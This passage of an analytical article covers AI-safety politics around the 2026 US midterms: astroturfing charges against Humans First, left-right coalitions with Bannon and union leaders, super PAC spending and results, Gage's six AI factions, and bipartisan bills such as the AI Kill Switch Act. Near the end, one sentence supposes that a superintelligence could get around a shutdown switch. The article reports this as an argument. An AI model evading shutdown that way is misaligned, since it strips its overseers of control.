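The accusation that Sacks spread came from Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer. In Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, he argues that effective altruists needed a conservative face because conservatives distrust effective altruism's donors, whom he calls "Bay Area progressives". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its supporters have paid for much of the work on AI safety. "Astroturf" is a political term for a fake grassroots movement.

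Some of the evidence supports him. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. When the Center's staff were looking for someone to lead the conservative wing, they asked Brendan Steinhauser, among others, and he suggested Kremer.

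Kremer said that Moskovitz hadn't given to the Center for several years, and that Humans First was already separate when she joined and has taken nothing from him. "I don't know him," she said. "Several years" is a slight exaggeration. Her claim that Humans First was already separate is hard to reconcile with the loan, which the group hadn't repaid by late summer. She wouldn't say how much the loan was.

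But the charge also requires the conservatives to have been duped or hired, and the evidence for that is poor. Allen was already summing up his views as "Humans First" in May 2025, before his talks with the Center. After the split, the group put much of its effort into opposing data centres. That would be an odd priority for a front controlled by safety donors, because blocking new buildings is a weak way to prevent extinction. The accusers also have interests of their own. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Marc Andreessen, who called the group's use of a progressive fundraising platform "concerning", gave $25 million to the campaign fund that opposes AI regulation.

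Humans First was still attacked after it became conservative. The Daily Wire's *Fake MAGA?* (Berrien) accused it of using a leftist network to organise its protests. A source familiar with the administration told Axios (*AI scrambles the political map*) that nobody in the group had any access to the White House. Its spokesman, Chris Barron, said he wasn't bothered by liberals with anti-Trump signs at its protests, because Trump's movement had always grown by converting people.

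At one of those protests, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, the local organiser learned from a journalist that Kremer had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Some progressives had already emailed her with worries about Humans First, but she wanted to talk about the data centre. The protesters Transformer interviewed included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. They knew little about Humans First beyond its name, so the group can't claim to have created their anger.

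### Sharing a stage with Bannon

*The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026), published by the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site, objects to these alliances from the left. It attacks Sanders, the AFL-CIO's Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union for appearing at the September Assembly with Bannon and Kremer. It calls Bannon a fascist and argues that union leaders make his politics respectable by appearing with him. Other speakers included Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who has promised deportations by plane, train or "starships".

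The Trotskyist site also complains that billionaires fund the organiser, the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. Schachtel makes much the same complaint about Humans First.

We can infer little about what Democratic voters think from a small revolutionary party, but the New Jersey progressives, who weren't revolutionaries, worried about much the same thing.

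McCoy answered the objection at the church in March. He said he had talked with people whose politics he didn't share, and added, "let's fight it out on other issues not under the tyranny of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. This is a strong answer for anyone who fears extinction or permanent rule by a machine's owner, because people can keep arguing about other issues only if they are alive and free. It is weaker for a union leader, because her main remedy for AI at work is stronger collective bargaining, which few Republicans in Congress support. Her disagreement with them about labour law is part of her disagreement about AI, so she can't set it aside.

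The speakers had fairly modest hopes for the Assembly. Weingarten wanted politicians to give safety as much weight as innovation, and pointed to an agreement with Microsoft that protects pupils' data. Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI over her son's death, wanted a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act and said parents wouldn't accept a bad AI law in exchange. Both spoke to Curi (2026) for *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*. Curi thought it far from settled that such alliances would produce policy.

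The Assembly produced a Pro-Human AI Coalition of more than 50 groups, formed to lobby state legislatures from January. The organisers also announced a "freeze AI" campaign, with a national walkout planned for 20 October.

### What the money bought in November

The midterm elections forced the groups to choose candidates, which the Declaration had not required. Much of the campaign money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In *The AI factions* (2026), Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November. The safety network and the populist groups together spent $44.4 million of it, compared with $27.9 million by the side that wants light regulation, though much of the safety and populist money also came from industry.

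| Network | Who is behind it | What it did in the general election | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Backed Republicans in three competitive races | Lost all three |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Backed candidates of both parties | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and teachers' unions | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |
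| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, formerly of the Harris campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |

Public First's biggest campaign effort had already failed. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million in June supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so voters could reject the safety network's candidate without rejecting his cause. The networks became cautious after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

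The populist groups seem to have done best. People have credited them with defeating all 11 of their targets, who were ten people because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on a late campaign against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026).

Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night. If each of the nine had an 80 per cent chance of losing regardless of what the populists did, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13 per cent of the time. But a national swing moves every race in the same direction, so all nine losing would be more likely than that, and perhaps not unusual. The groups also chose their targets, and a group that picks vulnerable opponents will have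 a good record even if its advertisements have no effect.

A political group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. The crypto industry's main network backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, points out that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

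The Ohio Senate race offers little evidence that either side's spending worked. Crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, from returning to the Senate, but he beat Husted. Tomorrow Together spent much less, so its money is unlikely to have made the difference.

Public First's results are a rough experiment because its network backed candidates from both parties. Four of its Democrats won, in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California. Four of its Republicans lost, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. One of the losing Republicans, Scott Singer, ran in a Florida district where Leading the Future supported the winner, Democrat Jared Moskowitz. Party explains this pattern much better than AI policy does. A proper test would compare these candidates with others of the same party in similar seats without AI spending.

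The wave could explain every loss except that of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, and one race is too few to prove anything.

Voters' opinions about AI may have contributed to the wave. Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. In an NBC exit poll, which Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters could give several issues that rating, and the question didn't separate worries about electricity bills from those about extinction.

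The funding also puts some of the allies in an awkward position. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the safety network, on condition that none of it is spent on elections. The Act that Sanders wants would pause the most advanced work at Anthropic, the safety side's richest backer. The non-profit has also passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises this as strange for a group that asks AI companies to be open.

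### Six factions

Gage sorts the people fighting over AI into six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists, who mostly shape the text of bills. The Higher Ground Institute has ties to Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for progressive campaigns, so it leans left. That makes Gage's warning about the left-wing populists' perfect record more credible, since she would have liked the record to be true. Only the Tech Right, AI Safety and the AI Populists spent serious money. The MAGA Populists, Bannon's and Kremer's side, had no super PAC in the fight.

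The two populist factions agree about data centres and oppose the Tech Right on the issue. Their alliance won on the ballot measures. The Tech Right also wants a single federal AI law that overrides state laws, which many in both populist factions oppose.

People usually call both the AI Populists and the AI Safety faction "pro-safety", but Gage thinks the label hides a real difference. The AI Populists believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology, while the safety faction believes advanced AI could be catastrophic. The AI Populists might therefore accept a safe superintelligence that the public owned, like the nationalists who would accept a government one.

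Even so, the safety faction Gage describes wants binding rules for the leading companies, which is Public First's position and much less than the Statement demands. None of her six factions is defined by wanting to prohibit superintelligence. She also has no faction for churches or parents' groups, which signed the Declaration but don't run campaign funds.

### Bills that attract both parties

The groups' clearest joint success came before the Statement existed. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* recounts that Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled. Ted Cruz and Blackburn negotiated a five-year version, but it collapsed after Bannon and others complained to her office. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Blocking a bill suits such a coalition because parents, unions and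 nationalists can all oppose it without agreeing on what should happen instead.

Passing the Act would require agreement on what should happen. Only Sanders and Casar put their names to it in September, and no Republican in Congress appears to have backed it since. Bannon also wants a ban, but he has no vote in Congress.

Less restrictive bills have attracted Republican sponsors. In July, two months before the Act, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Someone who accepts MIRI's argument would expect a superintelligence to get around the switch. A switch might still have helped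 in July, but only once OpenAI had noticed the break-in.

In September, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams reports would rely on voluntary guidelines. The groups that signed the Declaration did so partly because they don't trust the companies to regulate themselves, so the bipartisan bill contains very little that they want.

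Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to assess AI systems is closer to the coalition's demands. It was introduced in September 2025, went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and has had one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor, according to LegisLetter. Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote a year later.

Casar expected Democrats to win the House and began planning over the summer. He looked for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, where the two sides have long agreed. He wants to close loopholes that let data brokers collect Americans' information through companies. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so he can get hearings on the Act without Republican help, but he will still need Republican votes to end a filibuster in the Senate.
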